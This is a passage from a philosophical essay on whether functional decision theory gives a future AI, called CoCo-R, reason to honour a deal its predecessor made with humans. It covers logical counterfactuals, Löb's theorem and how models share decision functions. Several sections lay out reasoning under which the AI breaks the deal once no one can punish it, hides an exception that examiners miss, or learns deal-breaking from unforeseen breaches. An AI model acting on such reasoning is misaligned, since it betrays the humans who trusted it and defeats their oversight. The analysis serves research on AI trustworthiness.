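Suppose the winning number in a lottery was 7. The number 7 could not have been even, but the winning number could have been, since another ball might have come out. "My algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way. On the *de re* reading, it refers to the particular function that CoCo-R actually runs, whose outputs could not have been different. On the *de dicto* reading, it refers, in each possible world, to whichever function CoCo-R runs in that world.

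"If my algorithm had output 'break'", read *de dicto*, describes a world where CoCo-R came out of training with a different algorithm. That could have happened. Arithmetic stays the same, nothing absurd follows, and the probabilities remain coherent. Kocurek argues that FDT can still recommend one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion case. It also gives the answer its defenders want in Death in Damascus, where a man must decide whether to flee from Death, who has already predicted where he will be. If the predictor has some reliable indicator of how the agent's algorithm behaves, a different algorithm would probably have led to a different prediction. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent suppose it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act.

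The *de dicto* reading also suits agents that don't know how they make decisions, which includes nearly all humans. A particular function's counterfactual output is relevant only to someone who is sure they run that function. Anyone else has to divide their credence among several candidate functions, and only the *de dicto* reading accounts for this.

An assumption that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness forces the impossible reading. The agent must be certain that it runs a particular function, and stay certain while supposing that its algorithm gives an output which that function does not give. Given some modest further assumptions, the two readings are then equivalent. A person might meet this condition after years of therapy or a series of invasive brain scans, or because they are a decision theorist so convinced by the arguments for one theory that they are certain they would use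 it whatever it recommended. Kocurek notes that the condition violates a rule proposed by the philosopher Daniel Nolan, that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. Under Nolan's rule, someone who supposes that their algorithm gave a different output will imagine having had a different algorithm.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a variant of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if it made its decisions with a different function. They rejected it because a predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the agent's real function, so the agent would also have to imagine that all predictors of the real function predict as if that function behaved like the different one. The agent would then again be supposing something impossible.

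This objection assumes that the predictor keeps modelling the original function when the agent no longer runs it. But a predictor who studies the agent would have found a different function and predicted accordingly, with no change to mathematics. Twins are a harder case, because if one prisoner had run a different algorithm, her twin would still have run the old one, unless whatever changed the first prisoner also changed the second. None of the three cases Kocurek checks involves a twin, but CoCo-Q is an imperfect twin of CoCo-R.

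A second difficulty is that an agent with a different algorithm might want different things. Schwarz discusses this in *Why would you do that?*, a 2019 post about how to spell out CDT, the theory he favours. Somebody who is afraid of heights decides to stay away from a cliff edge, and we ask what would have happened if she had gone. If we assume that she would have had a motive, we probably have to imagine her without the fear, and walking along the cliff without fear may well be better than staying away with it. Decision theory would then wrongly imply that she should go. If we keep her fear, she goes because of some glitch in her brain and would presumably turn round at once and look for a doctor, which isn't what she wanted to know about either.

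CoCo-R faces the same choice when it supposes that it has an algorithm that breaks the deal. It might imagine an AI with different goals. Humans who examined such an AI could well have noticed the difference and withheld the benefit, as the argument requires. But this AI might also differ in other ways. For example, it might break the deal because it is so powerful that it needs nothing from anybody. CoCo-R would then count that power as an advantage of breaking the deal, just as the woman counts the absence of fear as an advantage of going to the cliff.

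Alternatively, CoCo-R can keep its goals and the rest of its reasoning as they are and imagine a single exception that applies only when the payment is due. A function with such an exception is possible. If the humans wouldn't have spotted the exception, they would have granted the benefit anyway, and CoCo-R would have had the full 10 without paying. On this version of the contingent reading, CoCo-R should break the deal.

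Dmitri, a commenter on Schwarz's post, suggests stipulating in advance what stays the same when we suppose something, for example that the woman's beliefs and desires don't suddenly change and that she doesn't turn round. Schwarz is still uneasy, because it's unclear what she would then say if asked why she was walking to the cliff. CoCo-R could likewise stipulate that its goals stay the same and that the humans read it as accurately as ever. That would give 6.3 against 1 again, but only because the stipulation puts back the arrow from the output to the forecast.

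### Agents that know their own code

Computer programs are the most likely exceptions to Kocurek's claim that agents don't know their own algorithms. Researchers devised FDT with artificial agents in mind, some of which might read their own source code. Kocurek accepts that Counterfactual Robustness may be reasonable for these agents. If it is, they have to suppose the impossible after all. He has a further reply for this case, about the worry about incoherent probabilities.

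Suppose an agent imagines a contradiction, "A and not A", and gives it probability 1. Then A and not-A would each seem to need probability 1, but the rules of probability require the two to add up to 1. Kocurek thinks this confuses two uses of the word "not". The theorist who writes down the rules always uses it in the standard way, but the agent may use it differently. Intuitionist logicians, for example, don't accept that every claim is either true or false, and a theorist can describe their credences without sharing their logic. So an agent can be certain of something it would express as "A and not A", while the probabilities in the theorist's description still add up correctly.

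This shows that an agent can suppose an impossibility without breaking the rules of probability, but it doesn't show which probabilities CoCo-R should have. CoCo-R can be coherent whether it is certain that the humans would have refused a deal-breaker or certain that they would have agreed.

Kocurek describes three families of accounts of when a counterpossible is true. Similarity accounts add impossible worlds to the usual ranking of worlds by closeness. MacAskill's missing atoms are a problem for these accounts in particular, though a defender can reply that a world where one sum is wrong and everything else is normal is closer to ours than a world without matter. Grounding accounts add points that stand for necessary facts to causal graphs, roughly as Yudkowsky and Soares do. These accounts still need to explain where the arrows in the graph come from.

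Kocurek has helped to develop the third family, which treats such suppositions as changes in what words mean. When someone says that there would be nine planets if Pluto were a planet, they are using "planet" in a wider sense, not imagining a change to the solar system. On this view, an agent evaluates a counterpossible by considering interpretations of the words that make the "if" part true and checking whether the "then" part is true as well. This at least explains how people could know whether counterpossibles are true, because they are used to considering other interpretations. CoCo-R could interpret "the output of my function" so that it comes out as "break", but it is unclear whether "the humans' forecast of my function" should change its meaning too.

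Kocurek says his account is incomplete. Of the vast number of possible interpretations, only a few are reasonable, and which ones depends on context. He doubts that any single ranking of worlds or any single graph is right for every case, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones bring them the most utility in typical situations. That could work for small deals that come up often, but an AI would have little chance to learn this way about a deal that divides up the future, because it faces that deal only once.

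### The same charge against causal decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has the same problem. In a deterministic world, an agent can take only one action, yet followers of CDT choose by imagining that they take others. They argue that any principled objection to the idea that agents can control a function's output will also count against the idea that agents can control their own physical acts. They add that someone who takes both boxes in front of a perfect predictor and then says that taking only one would have left her with nothing is imagining that a perfect predictor made a mistake.

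The philosopher Arif Ahmed has constructed cases that challenge CDT in this way. In one of them, from *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie has to choose between two bets on a proposition. Bet 1 pays her $10 if the proposition is true and costs her $1 if it is false. Bet 2 pays her $1 if it is true and costs her $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is $9 better either way. But the proposition is that yesterday's state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2. If the world is deterministic, Suzie loses $1 by taking Bet 1 and gains $1 by taking Bet 2. Ahmed believes that CDT nevertheless recommends Bet 1. In *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), he argues that CDT can avoid this type of counterexample only through a change that entails incompatibilism, the view that free choice and determinism exclude each other.

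Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (EDC, ch. 5), replies that bets like Suzie's don't clearly count as evidence against CDT. If the proposition is just that the past causes her to take Bet 2, she can arguably make it false by taking Bet 1. The proposition is then within her control, so CDT recommends the same bet as Ahmed. Schwarz takes another of Ahmed's cases more seriously. In it, you have strong evidence for a deterministic theory of physics, and you want to tell the truth. Raising your hand affirms the theory and lowering it denies the theory, so you should obviously raise it.

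CDT seems to recommend lowering your hand. It treats the state of the world 10,000 years ago as fixed, since you can't affect it now. Suppose that this state and the theory together entail that you will lower your hand. If you raise it, the theory must be false, and you have affirmed a falsehood. If you lower it, you have at least a small chance of denying one. If the state and the theory instead entail that you will raise your hand, then lowering it means the theory is false and you have correctly denied it. Lowering your hand looks better in both cases, even though you are confident that the theory is true.

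Defenders of CDT disagree about how to handle this case. Cian Dorr holds that if you had acted differently, the distant past would have been different too. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) keeps CDT and either adds impossible worlds to the standard account of counterfactuals or describes the problem cases in different terms. Schwarz is tempted to say that the relevant supposition is undefined. CDT would then give no verdict, and there would be no fact about what you should do.

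Schwarz also answers Yudkowsky and Soares more directly. In his 2018 post, he denies that followers of CDT have to imagine their bodies doing one thing while their decision function outputs another. When someone in Newcomb's problem considers taking one box, she also imagines her decision function outputting "one box". She might have had a different brain state, which would have produced a different act.

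On balance, FDT seems worse off than CDT. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws together rule out every act but one, but both could have been different, whereas the answer to a sum could not. CDT runs into trouble in peculiar bets about the past or the laws, while FDT, as Bentham's Bulldog stresses, needs its supposition about an algorithm's output every time it evaluates an option. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares have a point against anyone who rejects all impossible suppositions and then uses impossible worlds to defend CDT, a defence Schwarz himself once suggested.

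But even if CDT had equally serious problems, CoCo-R would still need to determine what the humans would have forecast if its function had output "break".

### A successor that doesn't know which function it runs

CoCo-R probably won't satisfy Counterfactual Robustness. Its developers might let it read its own weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and in one sense it would then know exactly which function it runs. But that wouldn't be enough for it to know what decision rule the weights implement. And if it asks what would have happened had its algorithm output "break", it can easily suppose that training had produced different weights, so the contingent reading is available to it.

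On this reading, however, the order of events matters. A predictor in Newcomb's problem can study an agent who already exists, and would have found something else if the agent had been different. CoCo-R gets its algorithm only after the humans have made their offer, so their forecast would have been the same if training had gone differently. For the forecast to change, CoCo-R has to suppose that its algorithm differs because something earlier did, such as a training plan that the humans had read. The plan is then a common cause of the forecast and of CoCo-R's choice, like the smoking lesion, and FDT ignores the resulting correlation.

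A timeless function doesn't have this problem, because its outputs have no date. So CoCo-R can suppose that one particular function had a different output, which might link its choice to the past, but this supposition has no settled meaning. Or it can suppose that it had a different algorithm. That is clear enough, but it doesn't link the choice to anything that happened before the algorithm existed.

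Bentham's Bulldog considers one more solution, in which CoCo-R, while undecided, asks what it would expect if it learned that its function outputs "break". This requires nothing impossible, and a forecast based on the training plan now counts in favour of keeping the deal. But any other correlation would count too. If a predictor only checks for a gene that usually goes with taking both boxes, an agent reasoning this way will take one box, although FDT is meant to recommend taking both. This makes FDT an updateless version of EDT. The blogger argues that considering only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help, because one can imagine an algorithm that checks people for the lesion and harms the health of those who have it. A successor might have good reason to keep deals on this basis, but it wouldn't be following FDT.

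Premise 2 survives only as a narrow form of the link through the humans' prediction. If the humans hold back the benefit, or a valuable part of it, until they have examined CoCo-R, then its algorithm exists before they make their forecast. "If it had been an AI that breaks deals, we would probably have noticed and refused" becomes an ordinary claim about how good their examination is. They would have to catch an AI whose reasoning is normal except when a payment is due and nobody can enforce it, since that is the hidden exception CoCo-R can imagine in itself.

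The link through the predecessor is much harder to support. On the contingent reading, CoCo-Q would have behaved the same whatever CoCo-R turned out to be, because CoCo-Q chose before CoCo-R had an algorithm. On the impossible reading, the link depends on how a function's output for one problem would vary with its output for another, which is Schwarz's unanswered question.

However, if the humans hold back part of the benefit, the value of their offer to the early AI depends on how a model it has never interacted with performs in an examination. The early AI may reasonably ask for more in return.

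## Formal agents that reason about their own output

A programmer who wanted CoCo-R to follow FDT would have to turn "suppose my function had output 'break'" into steps a computer can carry out. The two main methods researchers have tried are editing a graph and searching for proofs.

In the graph method of Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent sets its function's output directly and recalculates everything that depends on it. The graph therefore needs nodes for mathematical facts, such as one for 6288 + 1048 with most of its probability on 7336.

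The graph also needs one node for what the function does when an AI is weak and watched, and another for what it does when nobody can punish the AI. The link through the predecessor works only if these two nodes are connected, and whoever draws the graph has to decide whether to connect them.

Soares and Fallenstein show how much a graph depends on the person drawing it. In their example, an opponent copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Anyone given this description can draw an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's move and add a node for the random element. But nobody knows how to derive that graph from a molecular description of the world, and an opponent who works from a rough model of the agent is even harder to represent. CoCo-Q, which matched its successor 70% of the time in the earlier example, would be at least as hard to graph.

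### Searching for proofs

Proof search works without the graph. Soares and Fallenstein treat the world as a program that contains the agent and computes how well the agent does. The agent lists the possible results from best to worst. For each result, it goes through its policies and checks whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves "if I choose this policy, I get this result". It adopts the first policy for which there is a proof. Nobody has to identify the agent's copies or predictors, because any proof about the result has to take them into account.

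The method gives the hoped-for answer in a simple version of the deal, where the humans forecast CoCo-R perfectly by running its code. With the earlier payoffs, keeping the deal yields 7 and breaking it yields 0, because the humans foresee the breach and withhold the benefit. CoCo-R first looks for a way to get 10 and finds none. It then looks for a way to get 7, finds a proof that keeping the deal yields 7, and keeps it.

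As long as arithmetic is consistent, CoCo-R can't prove that it won't break the deal. This avoids the trouble one might expect from the logician's "if … then", which counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. If CoCo-R could prove that it won't break the deal, it could also prove "if I break, I get 10". But 10 is at the top of its list, so it would act on that proof and break the deal after all. Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

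This protection covers only an agent that is judging itself. Soares and Fallenstein also apply the method to a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Because it is provable that the program never outputs "Medium", it is also provable that if it outputs "Medium", the result is worth 3, so the method may pick Medium as the best choice. A successor that has CoCo-Q's code and records faces a similar problem if it uses proofs to work out what would have happened if CoCo-Q had cheated. It can prove that CoCo-Q didn't cheat, and therefore that cheating would have led to any outcome.

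The method also requires a device that can tell whether a proof exists. No computer can do this in general, so real agents have to stop searching at some point. Soares and Fallenstein accept this requirement because they want to define the best policy and don't expect anyone to run it.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* describes a simple agent that does stop. It can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of its world, and the world pays out whichever bill it takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*", where *x* is greater than *y*. It takes the five if it finds such a proof and the ten otherwise.

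Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If the agent's proof search is long enough, it always takes the five, even though it seems that no proof of P should exist.

1. Suppose that P has a proof the agent can find.
2. The agent finds it and takes the five.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half of P is true as well, simply because its "if" part is false.
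5. So if P is provable, P is true.

The agent can go through these steps itself, since it has both programs. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Even a sound system can prove this only for sentences it can already prove. So the agent proves P, takes the five, and thereby makes P true. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof contains no mistake.

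The same thing can happen with "keep" and "break". Suppose again that the humans forecast perfectly, and that CoCo-R keeps the deal unless it finds a proof that breaking it has a higher payoff. Let P be "if I break I get 0, and if I keep I get −3", where −3 means that it pays and receives nothing. If P is provable, CoCo-R breaks the deal. The humans have foreseen this and withheld the benefit, so CoCo-R gets 0. The claim about keeping is also true, because CoCo-R doesn't keep the deal. P is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. CoCo-R gives up a deal worth 7 because it has proved that it gets −3 if it keeps it.

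The error can also favour the humans. Suppose they grant the benefit whatever they expect CoCo-R to do, so that keeping the deal yields 7 and breaking it yields 10, and CoCo-R is programmed to break the deal unless it finds a proof that keeping yields more. The sentence "if I keep I get 7, and if I break I get 0" then supports itself in the same way, and CoCo-R keeps a deal it had no reason to keep. Its choice depends on which act its programmer attached to finding a proof, and not on whether the humans' offer depended on its output, which is the subject of premise 3.

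The agent could consider the shortest proofs first and act on whichever it finds. That works when the world is as simple as this one, because the genuine proof is short. However, *Embedded Agency* notes that spurious proofs are short too, and don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. In a world with human forecasters and several rounds of training, the genuine proof would be very long.

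Making the agent slightly unsure what it will do doesn't help much either. In the paper's example, an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right then has a definite expected value, but a terrible one, since the agent would be insane. An agent that always goes left for this reason is making a mistake. CoCo-R could likewise come to believe that it would keep the deal only if it were broken.

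### Troll Bridge

Many repairs keep the agent from knowing its own choice in advance. The "chicken rule", for example, makes the agent immediately take any act it proves it won't take. Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows that agents with such protection can still reason themselves out of a good act.

An agent is deciding whether to cross a bridge. It gets 10 for crossing safely and 0 for staying put. A troll will blow up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and the agent's axioms are inconsistent, in which case the agent gets −10. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, a rule that avoids the mistake in the five-and-ten problem.

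Suppose the agent crosses even though it has proved that crossing leads to −10. It crosses only if it has also proved that crossing leads to something better, so it has proved two incompatible things. Its axioms are then inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, and it doesn't cross.

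Some caution makes sense, because a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore can't establish that the bridge is safe. But the agent is certain that crossing would cause an explosion, when it should only be unsure.

In a second version, the agent assigns probabilities and can take a calculated risk. It follows a chicken rule, under which it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. The same kind of argument makes the agent certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stays put even if the payoff is -0.000001 for an explosion and 10 for a safe crossing.

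One commenter on the post finds the reasoning sane, arguing that an agent that crossed must have proved that crossing was a good idea, which it could do only if its logic was broken, so it had better not cross. Demski grants that this may be fair for the agent that relies on proofs alone. For the agent that uses probabilities, he thinks the argument is circular. He compares that agent to a chess player who rejects a winning queen sacrifice because only bad players sacrifice queens and a bad player would bungle the rest of the game. The player should work out what the move leads to before treating it as a sign of bad play. That seems right, although nobody in the discussion gives a general rule for when a supposition may include facts about the reasoner's own competence.

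Humans could set up a troll bridge for CoCo-R by accident. As a sensible precaution, they might examine CoCo-R before giving it the benefit, and withhold the benefit if it kept the deal only because its reasoning had broken down. If "broken down" means that the AI's axioms are inconsistent, and an AI that keeps the deal without getting the benefit loses 3, the payoffs have the same structure as the bridge. CoCo-R proves that keeping the deal leads to −3, so it breaks the deal. An actual examination would look for more ordinary faults, so the proof wouldn't carry over exactly.

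Demski's story retells an abstract example from an earlier post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. That post challenged the hope that proof length could be used to tell which suppositions to trust.

### Prices for unproved claims

Perhaps the trouble comes from asking for proof or certainty about arithmetic. CoCo-R could instead have a credence about what its function outputs, as mathematicians do about open conjectures. Logical induction is a theory of such credences. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a stock market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 50% on a given day will buy or sell its share for 50 cents that day.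 Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices.

This condition implies that a logical inductor comes to expect many sentences to be true before it can prove them, and that it strongly trusts its own reasoning. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper on the theory, covers a reasoner's beliefs about itself and presents the framework as a first step towards models of rational behaviour for agents with limited deductive power. So CoCo-R could have a sensible credence that its function will output "keep" without having proved it.

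But CoCo-R needs to know the value of breaking the deal even when it is going to keep it. It could divide the price of a share in "I break and I get 10" by the price of a share in "I break". Once traders expect it to keep the deal, both shares cost next to nothing. If they cost 0.1 and 0.2 cents, breaking has a 50% chance of bringing 10. If the first costs 0.01 cents instead, the chance is 5%. Both shares will end up worthless, so a trader who thinks the ratio is wrong can earn almost nothing by correcting it. The market therefore does very little to correct beliefs about acts the agent doesn't take, although it does correct beliefs about what happens.

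The agent could take each act occasionally, at random, so that these bets do pay out. Demski considers a logical inductor that does this and meets the troll repeatedly. This troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as an experiment. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, but it stops crossing once it finds the proof based on Löb's theorem. Demski leaves out the derivation, so this version has less support than the other two.

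### Whether other theories escape

MacAskill argued in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT's recommendations are indeterminate. Demski replied in the comments that other theories have the same problem and that FDT tries to face it directly. His example was EDT, which has serious difficulties with agents that are computer programs and "can prove too much about their own actions".

He is right about EDT, because an agent that is certain it will keep the deal gives breaking it a probability of zero, so the expected value of breaking it is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The probabilistic agent that refuses to cross the bridge follows EDT. Idealised models of learning agents run into related problems. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, is separate from the world it acts on, so it never has to predict itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness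 Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant that predicts its own actions and observations as one history. They try to prove that the failures people commonly attribute to AIXI as a model of an agent inside its world really occur.

Demski explains in a 2021 post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, that CDT does better than his reply suggests. He uses "CDT" there for any theory that keeps its suppositions about acts separate from its ordinary beliefs. Such an agent can prove that crossing leads to −10 and still assign a high value to crossing, so the argument about the troll doesn't apply to it. FDT with a ready-made graph belongs to this family, and should cross the bridge too because somebody has supplied the graph.

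Demski compares suppositions that don't have to follow proofs to probabilities, where people may start from different beliefs as long as they obey a few rules of coherence. The most permissive version would let CoCo-R reasonably hold either that the humans' forecast depends on its output or that it doesn't. Demski thinks that experiment alone can't distinguish between hypotheses under which an act's payoff depends on whether the agent takes it, so experience might not settle the matter.

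Demski rejects the permissive version. He argues that a bookmaker can use a set of bets to guarantee a loss for any agent whose suppositions about acts differ from its conditional expectations, which EDT uses. He proposes that the two should agree in situations the agent really meets but may differ in hypothetical ones, such as the one in the troll argument. He says he hasn't yet constructed a theory that does this. He also says none of the proposals in the post handles problems that require updatelessness, so even a finished version would leave premise 5 unsupported.

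### Networks that prove nothing about themselves

CoCo-R would presumably be a trained neural network, which doesn't choose by searching for proofs about its own code. *Embedded Agency* explicitly does not expect intelligent machines to fail in this way. It uses the five-and-ten problem to show that nobody can say how an agent should work out the consequences of its acts, even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum of money. Humans take the ten without difficulty. Someone who knows she will take it may think she would have to be blind to take the five, but this absurd thought does no harm because it concerns the worse option.

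Demski also exempts typical reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards and don't reason logically. A troll that punishes experiments can keep such an agent off the bridge only if the agent starts out with low expectations of crossing. An agent that starts out optimistic keeps crossing. So Löb's theorem gives little reason to fear that a real successor would reason its way into abandoning a good deal.

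A network could still learn its own answer without proving anything. CoCo-R might run copies of itself on the question of whether to pay and see what they do. If 999 of 1,000 copies break the deal, CoCo-R could reasonably conclude that the remaining one malfunctioned. It would then be judging the consequences of keeping the deal by the consequences of a malfunction, as in the cosmic ray case.

Learning by trial and error has a different, more realistic problem. *Embedded Agency* describes an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer would reject an applicant who habitually steals, but may not be able to predict a single theft committed as a random experiment, so the applicant may well profit from it. Similarly, if CoCo-R's training includes occasional random breaches of small deals, the humans can't foresee them and will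 already have granted the benefit. CoCo-R then learns that breaking a deal brings 10 and keeping it brings 7. To teach it otherwise, developers would have to make the benefit in each training case depend on what the model usually does in such cases, including those where nobody could punish it afterwards.

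## When two AI models count as running the same decision procedure

Even if an agent could work out what would follow if its function had output "break", it would still have to know which other systems run that function. For CoCo-R, the candidates are CoCo-Q and whatever model of CoCo-R the humans used to make their forecast. If neither runs the same function, premise 2 fails.

### Two calculators

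MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which systems count as running the same decision procedure. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country. The foreign one shows a minus sign where we would expect none and omits it where we would expect one, so it displays "–5" for 2 + 3.

If people in that country use the minus sign as we do, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and reverses the sign of the result, which is a different algorithm from ours. If they write plus five as "–5", both calculators do the same sum and only the notation differs. The foreign calculator's circuits are the same in either case. MacAskill concludes that which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how we read its inputs and outputs, and that the choice of reading is arbitrary.

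Even when the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent, whether the simulation runs the agent's algorithm depends on how one interprets the simulation. FDT recommends taking one box if it does and both if it doesn't. MacAskill thinks that requiring only a similar algorithm wouldn't help.

Most philosophical theories of when a physical system carries out a computation require only some mapping from physical states to computational ones. Such mappings are easy to find, so many things would count as running many algorithms at once. Suppose part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm. If the agent imagined its algorithm giving a different output, it would then have to imagine a different economy too, and CoCo-R would have to include irrelevant booms and crashes in the value of breaking the deal.

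In the comments on MacAskill's post, Demski agrees that a good account must not have this result. But he thinks we need facts about which computation a system is running for other purposes too. For example, whether an organism is suffering seems to him to depend on its computations, not on what it is made of. He adds that Bayesians already accept that the probabilities in a decision problem are partly subjective, so an agent might treat logical counterfactuals as subjective too.

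That may be enough to keep FDT viable as a theory, but it is a poor basis for a deal. To know whether CoCo-R will honor the deal, humans would first have to find out which systems it regards as running its algorithm, and it could reasonably answer "none of them".

### Predicting from nationality

A predictor can do well without running anything like the agent's algorithm. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. Or suppose she knows how the agent chose in the past, or has painted the transparent box his favourite colour, knowing he will find it hard to leave behind. A Newcomb problem only requires her to do better than chance. In each case FDT should recommend both boxes, because the prediction is merely correlated with the choice. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT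 would recommend both boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

Demski has some sympathy with this objection, though he isn't sure one should take a single box against such a crude predictor. He also suggests that nationality might involve a little real dependence. Suppose 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that affects how they choose between the boxes. One of these Scots who imagines choosing differently should perhaps imagine the whole 10% doing so, although that may not be enough to change the prediction.

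An AI model's developer is the closest thing it has to a nationality. Suppose the humans have watched 50 earlier models from one company, 45 of them kept their deals, and five of those 45 decide in the same way as CoCo-R. In the counterfactual where CoCo-R's function outputs "break", those five break their deals too, and the company's record falls from 90% to 80%. Humans who would make the offer at 90% would probably still make it at 80%. CoCo-R then gets the benefit either way and has no reason to keep its deal.

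MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a correlation and a prediction. Suppose a physical condition, like the smoking lesion, makes people likely to take one box and also causes money to be in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the condition instead works through another person, who checks for it and puts the money in if she sees that it will lead to one-boxing, FDT's defenders would presumably want to take one box, although very little has changed. She might understand what she is doing only partly, or not at all. One could also turn the physical process into a predictor piece by piece. Somewhere in such a series, a tiny physical change reverses FDT's advice.

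The humans could forecast CoCo-R using methods ranging from looking at the company's record, to reading the training plan, to experimenting with small imitations of CoCo-R, to simulating it in full.

Demski replies that every theory has such reversals. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, a slight change in the problem can reverse the advice of any theory that maximises expected utility. But in that example the agent loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong act near the point where the advice changes. In the deal where paying costs 3 and the forecast is right 90% of the time, keeping is better than breaking by 5.3 if the dependence exists and worse by 1.5 if it doesn't. If dependence is all or nothing, a tiny physical change moves the result from one figure to the other.

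An agent could avoid the jump by becoming gradually more confident in the dependence as the forecasting method becomes more detailed. The advice would then change at a confidence of about 22%, where the two acts are worth the same. This seems a good answer to the discontinuity objection, but it requires that there be a fact about the dependence for the agent to be uncertain about, and the example of the two calculators was meant to show that there isn't.

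### What two generations of a model share

CoCo-Q and CoCo-R have different weights and probably different architectures (the way the parts of the network are arranged). CoCo-R's training data is newer and may include accounts of the deal. The two models are also given different prompts (instructions and other text) and may have different goals.

The company may reuse training text and methods, train the new model on the old one's outputs, or even start from the old weights. Both models will probably have been trained on much of the same human writing about promises and decision theory. But whether these similarities mean the models share a decision function depends on how detailed the description of the function is.

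| Description of the function | Do CoCo-Q and CoCo-R share it? | What else shares it? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the weights compute | No | Exact copies |
| Choosing whatever best serves one's goals | Possibly | Many competent agents, human or artificial |
| Carrying out any deal that was worth making | Possibly | Honest traders, and a simple program that always pays |
| Giving one of two answers | Yes | A coin |

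Under the most detailed description of a decision procedure, no two generations run the same one, and neither do CoCo-Q and a version of it with a minor update. Looser descriptions cover CoCo-Q but also many unrelated systems. If CoCo-R shares a function with every honest trader in history, then imagining that this function outputs "break" means imagining a world in which trade never developed. That would give CoCo-R an enormous but absurd reason to keep the deal. The argument needs a description that includes CoCo-Q and excludes the traders, and nobody has a principled way to choose one.

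Goals raise the same difficulty. Two models with different goals run different functions if goals are part of the function, but they may run the same function on different inputs if goals are an input.

The same function can act differently when its inputs differ. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which Gemini 3 Pro cooperates up to the ninth round and defects in the tenth. The same model made all ten moves, and the obvious difference in the last round is that the other player has no later chance to retaliate. If CoCo-Q and CoCo-R shared a function like this, CoCo-Q would be honest and CoCo-R would break the deal once nobody could punish it.

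CoCo-R may also have records showing that CoCo-Q dealt honestly. If CoCo-R then imagines breaking the deal, it could conclude either that CoCo-Q must have cheated despite the records or that the two models never ran the same function. The second conclusion is much easier to believe. So whether they share a function seems to depend partly on what CoCo-R is about to do, which makes it hard for CoCo-R to rely on the shared function while it is still deciding.

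### A practical test of equivalence

A pragmatic version of FDT drops the question of whether two algorithms are really the same. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. It then looks for parts of the world that behave like its own decision process once it relabels their inputs and outputs. If *f* is the agent's function and *g* is the other system's, they match when

*g*(α(*x*)) = β(*f*(*x*))

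for every relevant input *x*, where α translates the inputs and β translates the outputs. For the two calculators, α leaves the sum alone and β reverses the sign of the answer. The calculators match, whatever the foreigners mean by a minus sign.

For each plausible match, the agent finds the policy that would be best if its choices also set the other system's outputs. It weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes the world behaves as CDT says. It departs from CDT only if it expects to gain. The US economy is then no longer a problem, because nobody has found a match between it and an agent's decisions that the agent could use.

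A match can also be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture may react alike to a very low offer but have nothing else in common. To find matches, the agent uses ordinary methods, such as comparing code or giving both systems a wide range of inputs and searching hard for one where they differ. It can use randomised trials to test whether a predictor's record comes from tracking people's decisions or only something that usually accompanies them.

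An agent of this kind takes both boxes against the nationality predictor and one box against a predictor who simulates it. A perceptive human who relies on instinct falls in between. Her prediction has some real connection to how the agent decides, but the connection is usually too weak for the agent to exploit, so the agent takes both boxes, and she usually predicts that it will. This is discouraging for deals, because the humans who forecast CoCo-R's behaviour will probably be closer to the perceptive human than to the simulator.

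The link through the predecessor has a different problem, which is that outputs can be relabelled. If CoCo-Q deals honestly and CoCo-R keeps the deal, their outputs match. But if the relabelling β swaps the two outputs, they also match when CoCo-Q deals honestly and CoCo-R breaks the deal. With calculators, a handful of sums is enough to show which relabelling is right, but a single deal is consistent with both relabellings.

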